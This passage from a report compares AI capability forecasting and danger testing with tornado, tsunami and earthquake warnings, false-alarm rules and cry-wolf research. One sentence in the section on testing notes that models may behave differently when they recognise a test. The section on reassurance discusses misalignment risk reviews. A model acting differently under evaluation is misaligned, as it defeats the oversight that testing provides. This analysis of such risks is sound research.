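Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Forecasters most often cite the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long skilled people need to do it. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer.

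The time horizon has doubled about every four months, which is roughly an eightfold increase in a year. If a certain kind of cyberattack takes an expert 80 hours and the best model has a horizon of 20 hours, two more doublings would bring the attack within reach in about eight months. Anyone can make this calculation because METR publishes its results, but it works only if the attack resembles METR's tasks.

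The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about five months of progress, so the eight months in the example could be three or 13.

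It is also unclear whether the trend will hold. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at 4.3 months if growth is exponential, but argues that the data fit other paths as well. Exponential growth and growth with a shrinking doubling time look similar so far, but they imply very different dates for reaching a given capability level.

The tasks are another limitation. When METR (2026) described the method's limits in January, all the tasks were self-contained, and none involved the back-and-forth with a human that most long projects require. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models approached the top of the range. Correcting one mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

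METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its update, describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress has been fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. A computer can also check whether a break-in succeeded, so hacking skill may well improve faster than a general trend suggests.

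Trends can also change pace. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time that reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* looked at the developers separately and found that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

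Analysts disagree about what caused the later speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR also estimated that AI's own contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the increase. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The cause matters because the gain from reinforcement learning may come only once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep shortening the time available. Either way, anyone who had extrapolated Anthropic's earlier pace would have had about half as much time as expected.

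AI systems' scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply in little more than a year. The index tests them on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as design and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the test, reported that the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

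A year after the first of those scores, AI was doing two projects in five, although that first score was low enough for a reader to conclude that such work was years away. The index is still useful as an advance signal if people check it often. But it covers ordinary commercial work, so a security team can't tell from a rise from 21% to 41% whether the new model can break into its network.

### Testing unreleased models

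Developers can test for dangerous abilities directly. They might ask a model to find a flaw in a copy of a real program and write code that exploits it, or check whether its advice would help a novice make a biological weapon. This is how Anthropic learned about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Developers can run these tests at several points during development, and the warning lasts until they release the model, someone steals it, or a rival builds one with the same ability. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which suggests that a rival may sometimes be very close behind.

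*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* compares capability tests to tripwires, because they detect that a model has crossed a threshold but don't predict when it will. These tests are the basis of if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a stated measure if a model shows a stated ability. Published thresholds differ between developers, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

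Regulators and researchers have tried to use this approach to get earlier notice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Chinese framework with two levels. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets closer oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release. These are rather like a tornado watch and a tornado warning. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models will reach it. If developers publish good estimates, governments will have time to prepare, but the estimates depend on the same uncertain trends as everyone else's. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also recommends setting thresholds in advance and testing before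 deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

A test can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for, or one that the model shows only with better instructions or tools. For instance, testers who did not know about step-by-step prompting would have reported that early models could not add large numbers. Tests can also overstate ability. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic checks were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make the results a poor guide to what they do in real use.

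Developers decide who sees the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators looked at confidential material about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers. Readers therefore had to take much of the assessment on trust.

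### Do trends leave time to prepare?

People who trust the trends have a strong case. The doubling time of METR's time horizons holds up under reanalysis, and the known changes in the pace of capability growth have been about twofold. Even the sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss was not visible in the broad capability indices. Many apparent jumps turn out to be gradual when testers give partial credit, so better tests could give more warning. Governments have also used trends successfully. The Five Eyes warned about cyberattacks in June 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in followed in July.

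An AI capability jump could surprise defenders even when the overall trend is predictable, because the averages that make the trend smooth remove details that defenders need. A hospital, for example, needs to know which of its systems an attacker could soon break into, and it cannot learn that from a score on a capability index. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* compares this problem to pandemic planning. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, and they were of little use when COVID-19 arrived. An AI forecast could similarly be right about the year and the general level of ability but still leave defenders protecting the wrong systems.

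The evidence supports the view that overall capability follows predictable trends, but that specific abilities can appear unexpectedly. These trends are reliable enough to justify something like a tornado watch, but nobody has yet shown that they can justify a warning about a particular ability before someone tests a model that has it.

### How AI differs from tsunamis and storms

Tsunami centres can warn people early because seismic waves travel faster than the tsunami. The closest equivalent in AI is pretraining loss, which developers can measure before a model is finished. But outsiders learn about a fall in loss only if a developer publishes it, whereas seismometers around the world detect large earthquakes without anyone's permission. Loss is also a less specific signal than seismic waves, and is more like rotation in a thunderstorm. Forecasters know roughly how often rotation is a misleading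 sign, but nobody has comparable figures for loss.

Unlike a tsunami crossing an ocean, a new AI model can reach users around the world on the day of its release, and a thief can copy it over the internet. The delays come from developers, who take months to train a model and may hold it back for further tests. They can lengthen these delays, which no one can do with a tsunami, but they can also shorten them to get ahead of a competitor.

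AI researchers have no counterpart to the formula for a tsunami's speed. They have only trends fitted to past models, and OpenAI's rate of progress on loss changed severalfold in 2026. They also have far fewer cases to learn from than tornado forecasters, since METR had only 13 OpenAI models from about four years. Experiments with small models help make up for the lack of cases, as simulations do for great tsunamis. But a method that works for small models could fail for the largest ones, just as Japan's quick method of estimating magnitude failed for the huge earthquake of 2011.

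Unlike a tornado warning, a warning about a software flaw can't be limited to one geographic area, because the same program may run in hospitals and banks on every continent. It can still limit disruption by naming the program or cryptographic method at risk. But a warning that AI systems in general are about to get better at hacking applies to almost everyone.

Unlike a wave, AI developers and their rivals can react to a published forecast. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. A rival that learns which level of loss brought mathematical breakthroughs also has a target. Developers could instead react in a safer way, as Pachocki hopes. He proposed that they adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and stay below each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomes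 shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One, in Lorica's summary, is that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Their models could then keep gaining abilities while the published loss stayed the same.

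## How likely must a danger be before a warning is worth issuing?

An unlikely danger can deserve a warning if the loss would be severe and people can protect themselves with little effort or expense. Weather researchers have a simple rule for the lowest probability at which people should act. The same rule gives how many false alarms are worth accepting for each real event, which is often far more than people expect.

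### The cost-loss rule

*Ensemble downscaling in coupled solar wind-magnetosphere modeling for space weather forecasting* illustrates the rule with a satellite operator. The operator can protect a satellite from damaging solar disturbances by putting it into safe mode, which interrupts service. Suppose the interruption costs C = $200,000 and safe mode would prevent a loss of L = $20 million, and let p be the probability of a damaging disturbance.

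An operator who uses safe mode pays C whatever happens. One who carries on as normal loses L with probability p, which is an average loss of p × L. Safe mode is therefore the cheaper choice when

C < p × L, or p > C ÷ L

The fraction C ÷ L is the cost-loss ratio. Here it is 1%, so the operator should act whenever the chance of damage is above 1%.

Suppose the operator gets 100 warnings, each with a 1% chance of being right. On average, 99 are false alarms and one is a hit. Going into safe mode 100 times costs $20 million, which is what the hit saves. With fewer than 99 false alarms per hit, the operator saves money overall. In general, the break-even number of false alarms per hit is L ÷ C − 1.

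The AI researcher Katja Grace uses the same figure for warnings about AI. She argues that if a wolf attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, preventing one attack justifies up to 99 false alarms. She thinks people who see real risks from AI keep quiet for fear of being accused of crying wolf. But a warning about something terrible is worth giving even when the event is improbable, so most good warnings will be about events that don't happen. Grace accepts that alarmists could use this argument to excuse any number of false alarms, and proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them.

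The limit of 99 depends on how well protection works, because L includes only the loss that protection would prevent. If safe mode saved the satellite half the time, L would halve and the limit would fall to 49. The rule also assumes that a loss 100 times as large is 100 times as bad. If the loss would bankrupt a company, that company has reason to act at a lower probability.

By this standard, the US limit for tornado warnings, a false alarm ratio (FAR) of 71%, looks strict. It allows only about two and a half false alarms per correct warning, although half an hour in a basement is a small burden for a family compared with the harm a tornado could do. One possible justification is that people might stop responding to warnings if many more were false.

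### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, explains why a warning service can't reduce both missed events and false alarms just by changing its warning threshold. Suppose a radar scores every storm for rotation. Storms that go on to produce a tornado score higher on average, but some harmless storms score higher than some dangerous ones. Forecasters have to choose a threshold and warn about every storm above it. If they lower the threshold, they catch more tornadoes but also warn about more harmless storms. To reduce both kinds of error, they need a detector that separates the two groups more clearly.

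The table shows an invented season of 1,000 storms, 100 of which produce a tornado. The scores for storms with and without tornadoes each follow a bell curve, and the two averages are two standard deviations apart.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning | 70 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Harmless storms with a warning | 63 of 900 | 325 of 900 |
| False alarm ratio | 47% | 77% |

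The loose threshold adds 287 warnings and catches 25 more tornadoes, so about 9% of the extra warnings are right, compared with 23% of all warnings under the loose threshold. An office deciding whether to loosen its threshold should compare the cost-loss ratio with the 9%, because it would issue the other warnings anyway.

The false alarm ratio is much worse for rare events. Suppose the office keeps the strict threshold and the same radar, but only one storm in 1,000 produces a tornado. Among 100,000 storms, forecasters would still warn of 70 of the 100 tornadoes, but they would also warn about 7% of the 99,900 storms without tornadoes, which is 6,993 false alarms. The false alarm ratio would rise from 47% to 99%, or about 100 false alarms per hit. A long run of false alarms may therefore mean that the danger is rare, not that the detector is bad.

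### Would a looser threshold protect more people?

A warning protects only the people who respond to it. In the invented season, suppose 60% of people respond to warnings under the strict threshold, which has a probability of detection (POD) of 0.70. The service then protects 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the people in the tornadoes' paths. The loose threshold, with a POD of 0.95, would protect fewer people only if the response rate fell below 0.42 ÷ 0.95 = 44%.

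This calculation leaves out what people spend on responding to the extra false alarms. *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning*, a review of earthquake alerts, gives a formula that includes it, which Minson and colleagues devised:

cost reduction = (1 − (f + 1) ÷ r) ÷ (m + 1)

In the formula, f is the number of false alarms per hit, m is the number of misses per hit, and r is L ÷ C, the loss prevented divided by the cost of protecting. A result of 100% would mean warnings removed the whole cost of the hazard, and a negative result would mean people would be better off without warnings. The next table applies the formula to both thresholds, first assuming that everyone responds. The last column gives the response rate at which the loose threshold does as well as the strict one does with a 60% response rate.

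| Loss ÷ cost | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Response needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 91% | 45% |
| 20 | 63% | 74% | 51% |
| 10 | 57% | 53% | 64% |

When the loss is 100 times the cost of responding, the extra false alarms hardly matter, and the response rate needed rises only from 44% to 45%. When the loss is ten times the cost, the loose threshold is worse even if people keep responding as before. The choice of threshold therefore depends on both the cost of each response and how much false alarms discourage people from responding. Researchers have tried to measure that discouragement.

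Forecasters and the public may also want different thresholds. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* worked out the best rule for each, using forecasts with eight levels of severity and warnings that ran from green through yellow and amber to red. The best rule for the typical user issued a red warning from the sixth level up, but the best rule for the forecaster never issued one. In the model, false alarms harmed the forecaster greatly, and the forecasts were very uncertain at the highest levels. A service that sets its threshold by the harm false alarms do to its own staff will therefore give the public too few strong warnings.

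### Japan's one-in-a-hundred advisories

Japan has tried warning millions of people about an event that will almost certainly not happen. It issues advisories after a large earthquake to tell people that a much larger one, a megaquake of magnitude 8 or above, is more likely than usual.

The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first megaquake advisory on 8 August 2024 for the Nankai Trough, a boundary between tectonic plates off the Pacific coast. The government estimates that a megaquake there could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Under the rule that Toda, Stein and Sevilgen describe, any earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more inside the area where experts expect the megaquake triggers an advisory. The seismologist Naoshi Hirata put the chance of a larger earthquake in the following week or so at about one in several hundred, according to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever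 mega-earthquake alert*.

The system has three levels (The Japan Times, 2024). The lowest means that experts are still analysing an earthquake. At the middle level, used in August 2024, people are advised to secure furniture, check supplies and evacuation routes, and agree how to contact their families. The highest follows an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on the plate boundary. People who would not have time to escape a tsunami are then told to evacuate for a week, according to a leaflet from Japan's Cabinet Office. A week would have covered the second great earthquake in 1854, which came about 32 hours after the first, but not the one in the 1940s, which came about two years later.

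After the Nankai Trough advisory, the prime minister cancelled a trip to Central Asia and the government told 707 municipalities to review their plans, while officials urged people to carry on with daily life, according to Newsday (2024). A University of Tokyo survey of 5,600 people found that 83% had heard of the advisory. About 20% checked supplies such as food and water, 2% changed travel plans and 21% did nothing in particular. Naoya Sekiya, a professor at the centre that ran the survey, thought people had paid more attention to being told they could live normally than to the call for caution, according to Jiji Press' *8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024). Ohtani and Hayashi's *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* also found that the advisory had little effect on how well people prepared.

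Japan issued its first megaquake advisory for the country's north on 9 December 2025, less than three hours after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori. It covered 182 municipalities from Hokkaido to Chiba, near Tokyo. The Cabinet Office's briefing on these advisories, *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報の発表に伴いとるべき防災対応*, puts the chance of a megaquake at about 0.1% in an ordinary week and about 1% in the week after such an earthquake. The higher figure comes from worldwide records of 1,529 such earthquakes, 19 of which were soon followed by a much larger one. If that record is a good guide, Japan should expect about 79 false alarms for every correct warning.

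The cost-loss rule helps explain the advice that came with these figures. Precautions that cost less than a thousandth of the loss they prevent are worth taking every week, and the advisory reminded people to check them. Precautions that cost between a thousandth and a hundredth of the loss are worth taking during an advisory but not in an ordinary week. The "special preparations" the government asked for, such as keeping an emergency bag at hand and being ready to leave at once, plausibly fall in that range. Closing businesses across seven prefectures for a week would probably cost too much, and the government asked people to keep working.

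Few residents followed the new parts of the advice. *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報の防災対応力向上に向けた取組について* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026) reports a survey of 3,500 residents, 101 businesses and 189 local governments. Among residents, 77% had heard of the advisory, 24% stocked or checked food and water, and 8% kept themselves ready to leave at once. Another 22% did nothing because they were already prepared, and 35% did nothing although they were unprepared. Only 3% cancelled or postponed trips, and 2% moved somewhere safer. Of the businesses, 64% made sure they could reach their staff and 44% inspected their facilities. Two businesses had customers cancel, and two suspended some transport routes.

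The advisory's costs were low, but it also gave people little protection. It ended after a week with no megaquake. A Cabinet Office official said people had generally accepted it calmly (Adnkronos' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025)). The Cabinet Office called the advisory a practice swing rather than a swing and a miss. That description is fair if people use the week to prepare for later earthquakes, but more than a third of those surveyed had not prepared before the advisory and did not prepare after it was issued.

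A second northern advisory followed in April 2026. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報の発表に伴う防災対応について（4月20日三陸沖を震源とする地震）* (2026) found that awareness had risen to 87% but people did almost the same things as before. Again, 35% were unprepared and did nothing. A third of local governments had done nothing to publicise the system between the two advisories, mostly because they had seen no occasion to do so.

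Japan accepts many misses as well as many false alarms. Its transport ministry warns that earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more often strike when no advisory is in force (MLIT, 2026), so relaxing whenever there is no advisory would be a serious mistake.

### When reassurance is wrong

Telling people they are safe can do more harm than saying nothing, because they may then take fewer precautions. In early 2009, months of small earthquakes were worrying people in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A local technician was predicting large earthquakes from measurements of radon gas, a method seismologists did not consider reliable. Scientists and officials met there on 31 March to assess the risk. The deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, but small earthquakes release far too little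 energy to prevent a large one.

Six days later, at 3:32 am on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some families in L'Aquila customarily spent the night outdoors after a tremor. Two tremors had shaken the city in the hours before the earthquake, and relatives of the dead testified that the official reassurance had persuaded people to stay inside. In 2012 a court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence from six years to two.

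Most series of small earthquakes end without a large one, so the authorities had no strong case for evacuating the city. But a night in the car is a minor inconvenience for a family, and even a small chance of a large earthquake could have justified it. The authorities could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, as Japan's advisories do. Instead, an official made a second unfounded prediction while trying to calm people after the first.

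AI developers also publish reassurance, though with far more supporting evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The previous rating had been "very low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing that one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, had had a gap for 11 months. Its earlier reassurance had relied on that classifier.

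Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

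If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, a jump in capability could make the reassurance out of date. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The assessment of "low" therefore applies to the models Anthropic assessed in the summer of 2026, and a much stronger model should get a new one.

A developer can also miss an early warning while the risk of catastrophe is low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examines the danger that AI will automate research, including AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to work like a tornado watch, so it may be time to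 prepare even when no disaster is imminent.

### Can the rule guide warnings about AI?

The rule needs a probability, and people disagree about what that probability is for AI. Japan could base its 1% on 1,529 earthquakes, but nobody has a comparable record of jumps in AI capability, and experts can read the same evidence differently. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Words such as "low" don't help much either, because one in 1,000 is low but may still be high enough to justify a small precaution.

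The cost of protection also varies widely. Suppose a new model could help criminals do $50 billion of damage, and that all of it could be prevented either by updating the most exposed software for $50 million or by delaying the model at a cost of $1 billion. The update is worthwhile if the probability of this damage exceeds 0.1%, and the delay if it exceeds 2%. Experts whose estimates ranged from 0.5% to 10% would all support the update but disagree about the delay.

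A delay by one developer may prevent very little if a competitor is about to release a similar model. L in the rule would then be much smaller than $50 billion, and the threshold much higher. Delaying the whole industry could prevent more of the damage, but it would cost far more. That cost would include whatever good the delayed models would have done, for example in medicine.

Protection often benefits people other than those who pay for it. If the developer in the example would bear only a tenth of the damage, or $5 billion, a $1 billion delay would be worthwhile for it only if the probability of the damage were above 20%. Between 2% and 20%, the delay would benefit society but lose the developer money. Developers do sometimes accept such costs. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a list in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included delaying Claude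 Mythos among costly safety decisions. Conversely, an outside group that calls for a delay pays almost none of its cost, so it may set its threshold too low.

The rule is hard to use when the possible loss is extremely large. If the loss is human extinction, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any expense. Nobody can reliably distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, yet the two could lead to opposite decisions. An expensive measure against such a danger needs some evidence that the probability is more than a guess, and some reason to think the measure would reduce it.

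AI warnings are also hard to score afterwards. A tornado leaves damage whether or not people sheltered, so forecasters can tell a hit from a false alarm. But if a warning leads companies to repair a software flaw and no attack succeeds, the warning may look like a false alarm to outsiders. Investigators could look for failed attempts to exploit the flaw, but would not always find them. Grace's proposal to score people's records would work best for predictions with a date and an outcome anyone can check, such as whether criminals will use a particular method within three months.

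Even so, a rough threshold is better than none. Someone who refuses to act on a warning has still made a judgment about the probability and the cost, and stating a threshold lets others challenge that judgment. *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* calculated the value of its forecasts for a range of cost-loss ratios, because the researchers did not know the cost of preventing an outbreak or the cost of the outbreak itself. An AI developer or a government could similarly evaluate a measure over a range of probabilities. If the measure is worth taking even at the lowest credible probability, they can adopt it without agreeing on a more exact estimate.

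Choosing the threshold before the evidence arrives also helps. Japan's rule let officials issue the December 2025 advisory less than three hours after the earthquake, in the middle of the night, without first having to agree on how worried to be. If-then commitments apply the same idea to AI models. A developer could agree in advance to pause briefly for more tests if credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for an expensive measure, such as the $1 billion delay. The pause would cost much less than the delay and might narrow the range of estimates enough to decide.

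## Do false alarms make people stop responding?

False alarms probably make some people slower or less willing to respond to the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It is usually smaller than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, and some large studies found no effect at all. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory by telling volunteers that they would get a painful shock and then cancelling it. Every false alarm made his warnings less credible, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Since his book *Cry Wolf* appeared in 1984, researchers have tried to find out whether people react the same way to real storms.

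### Tornado deaths and injuries

The case for a large effect rests on casualty records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, examined US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to see whether they killed more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. They controlled for the strength of each tornado, the length of the warning and the number of tornadoes in the area. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

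Casualty records don't depend on people remembering or admitting what they did. But Simmons and Sutter could not observe how people responded to warnings, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, note that the false alarm ratio varies with the time of day, population density and the frequency of tornadoes. In thinly populated areas, for example, a tornado may pass unseen, so a correct warning is recorded as a false alarm. The same areas may have fewer solid buildings to shelter in and longer drives to hospital. Deaths are also so rare that estimates based on them are uncertain.

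Until October 2007, tornado warnings covered whole counties, and all of Simmons and Sutter's data come from that period. Forecasters now draw polygons that are on average about 40% as large as those warning areas, so fewer people get warnings about storms that don't reach them.

### What people did after a warning

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in 17 places, each within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning there, and 804 people described what they had done. The researchers then compared these answers with each county's official false alarm ratio over about three years.

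People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act. For each extra percentage point in the false alarm ratio, the odds of taking any protective action fell by about 2%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by about 5%. The correlations in the paper imply that about 37% of respondents sheltered, 47% looked for more information or protected their property, and 16% did nothing. If the ratio were ten points higher, the model would predict about 31% sheltering and 21% doing nothing.

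Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct statistical evidence that false alarms affect protective behaviour, and they urged readers to treat it with caution. Only 11% of the households in their sample took part. The survey reached only landlines, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of residents. A more basic problem is that the 804 respondents came from 17 places, so there were at most 17 different false alarm ratios to compare. The analysis also did not account for the differences between events, which ranged from false alarms to violent tornadoes, even though a family that can see a large tornado coming will probably shelter however many false alarms the county has had.

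Other factors mattered at least as much as false alarms. The odds of acting were less than half as high for people without a family emergency plan as for people with one. In the model, the false alarm ratio would have to rise by 38 points to make as much difference.

In a larger survey, neither a county's official false alarm ratio over the previous five years nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted after a tornado watch or warning. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people online in 12 south-eastern US states in the summer of 2016. It asked whether they had done anything, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies.

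Too small a sample is unlikely to explain this result. Based on the standard errors that Lim and colleagues report, a ten-point rise in the ratio probably lowers the odds of acting by no more than about 6%, whereas Trainor and colleagues' estimate implies a fall of 18%. The two surveys' findings therefore conflict, at least for the places and behaviour they covered.

One weakness of the south-eastern survey is that it mostly compared people who had seen many false alarms with people who had seen even more. The average county false alarm ratio was about 87%, and 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. If the effect of false alarms levels off once most warnings are false, this survey would have missed that effect. Another weakness is that respondents were recalling events that might have happened long before, whereas Trainor's team called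 people within weeks.

Most older research also found little or no effect. Trainor and colleagues review this research, citing studies of hurricanes, tornadoes and floods. One of these, Dow and Cutter's 1998 study of hurricanes, found that false alarms did not significantly affect people's decisions to evacuate. Hurricanes may be an easy case for a warning service, because people can follow the storm for days and see it turn away, so they know that the danger was real and why it didn't arrive.

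### Few people know the false alarm ratio

For the cry-wolf effect to work as it does in the fable, people have to notice that earlier alarms were false. Surveys suggest that they miss many. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated, on average, that 39% of warnings in their area were false alarms, less than half the true figure. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale, where one meant "never", although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most of the areas. In both surveys, people's impressions were almost unrelated to the official figures.

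This makes Trainor and colleagues' main result harder to explain. False alarms could still change people's habits even if they can't say how many there were. Or counties with high false alarm ratios may differ in some way the researchers didn't measure.

Several studies have looked at what people believe about false alarms instead of the official record. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) combined a large regional survey with the National Weather Service's records. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in an imagined tornado warning. Unlike the other two teams, Ripberger and colleagues found that people's impressions partly reflected the record. But an answer about an imagined warning has no consequences for the person giving it. Someone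 who distrusts the government generally may also call its warnings inaccurate and say they would ignore them, even if no false alarm caused the distrust.

*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 997 people in Japan's Kyushu region. Residents' impressions of how often flood warnings were false again had no significant relationship with the official false alarm ratio where they lived. But those who thought warnings were often false were less likely to evacuate. This effect was weaker among people who felt positive about false alarms, for instance because they were glad nothing had happened.

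Lim and colleagues found the opposite. For each extra percentage point in the false alarm ratio that people perceived, the odds that they had acted were nearly 1% higher. People who thought the alerts were accurate were also more likely to have acted, so the survey appears to link action to both good and bad opinions of the warnings. Acting on warnings may itself lead people to perceive more false alarms, because someone who goes to the basement for every warning has more reason to remember the times when no tornado came than someone who stays put.

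In the same survey, 58% agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess future warnings. More than half said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. People reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. These answers describe how people expect to behave, but they don't suggest that false alarms have made the public hostile.

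When asked why they had failed to act in the past, 1,341 respondents said they had not believed the storm was a threat, while only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. Respondents could choose several reasons, and 868 said that a previous experience had indicated they were not in danger. Some of those experiences were probably false alarms, so the survey may understate the influence of false alarms.

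### Justified and unjustified false alarms

Weather services count every warning without a tornado as the same kind of error, but many people distinguish justified false alarms from unjustified ones. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to describe a false alarm, 41.1% described a justified one, where forecasters had good reason to warn but the tornado did not form or went another way. Another 35.2% described an unjustified one, where someone raised the alarm without good reason. Their examples included a spotter who only thought he had seen a tornado, and one person accused the forecasters of lying. A further 6.8% thought of a test or a faulty siren, and 2.3% said there was no such thing as a false alarm.

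In *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), Barnes and colleagues had already proposed recording this difference on a continuum instead of dividing forecasts into right and wrong. The continuum separates real mistakes from forecasts that failed because the weather was uncertain. A tornado that passes just outside the warned area would be a close call.

Counting close calls separately can greatly change a service's apparent record. Suppose an office issues ten warnings and tornadoes follow four of them, giving an official false alarm ratio of 60%. If three of the other six storms produced a tornado a mile outside the warned area, residents may remember seven good warnings and three bad ones, a ratio of 30%. This could partly explain why people's estimates of the ratio are so low. In Kyushu, most people counted a flood warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level or overflowed.

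But some people have a stricter standard for false alarms than the weather service does. Lim and colleagues cite a study in the southern United States in which residents counted any watch, warning or siren as a false alarm unless a tornado was clearly present. So even a watch that worked as intended can damage the service's reputation.

Unjustified false alarms probably do more harm than justified ones, but the evidence is weak. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, how people defined a false alarm did not predict whether they acted. People who defined false alarms as unjustified reported more of them in a simple comparison, but fewer once the researchers allowed for other factors. The survey also asked only what the term meant to people, not whether the false alarms they had experienced were justified.

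### Experiments with salt and storms

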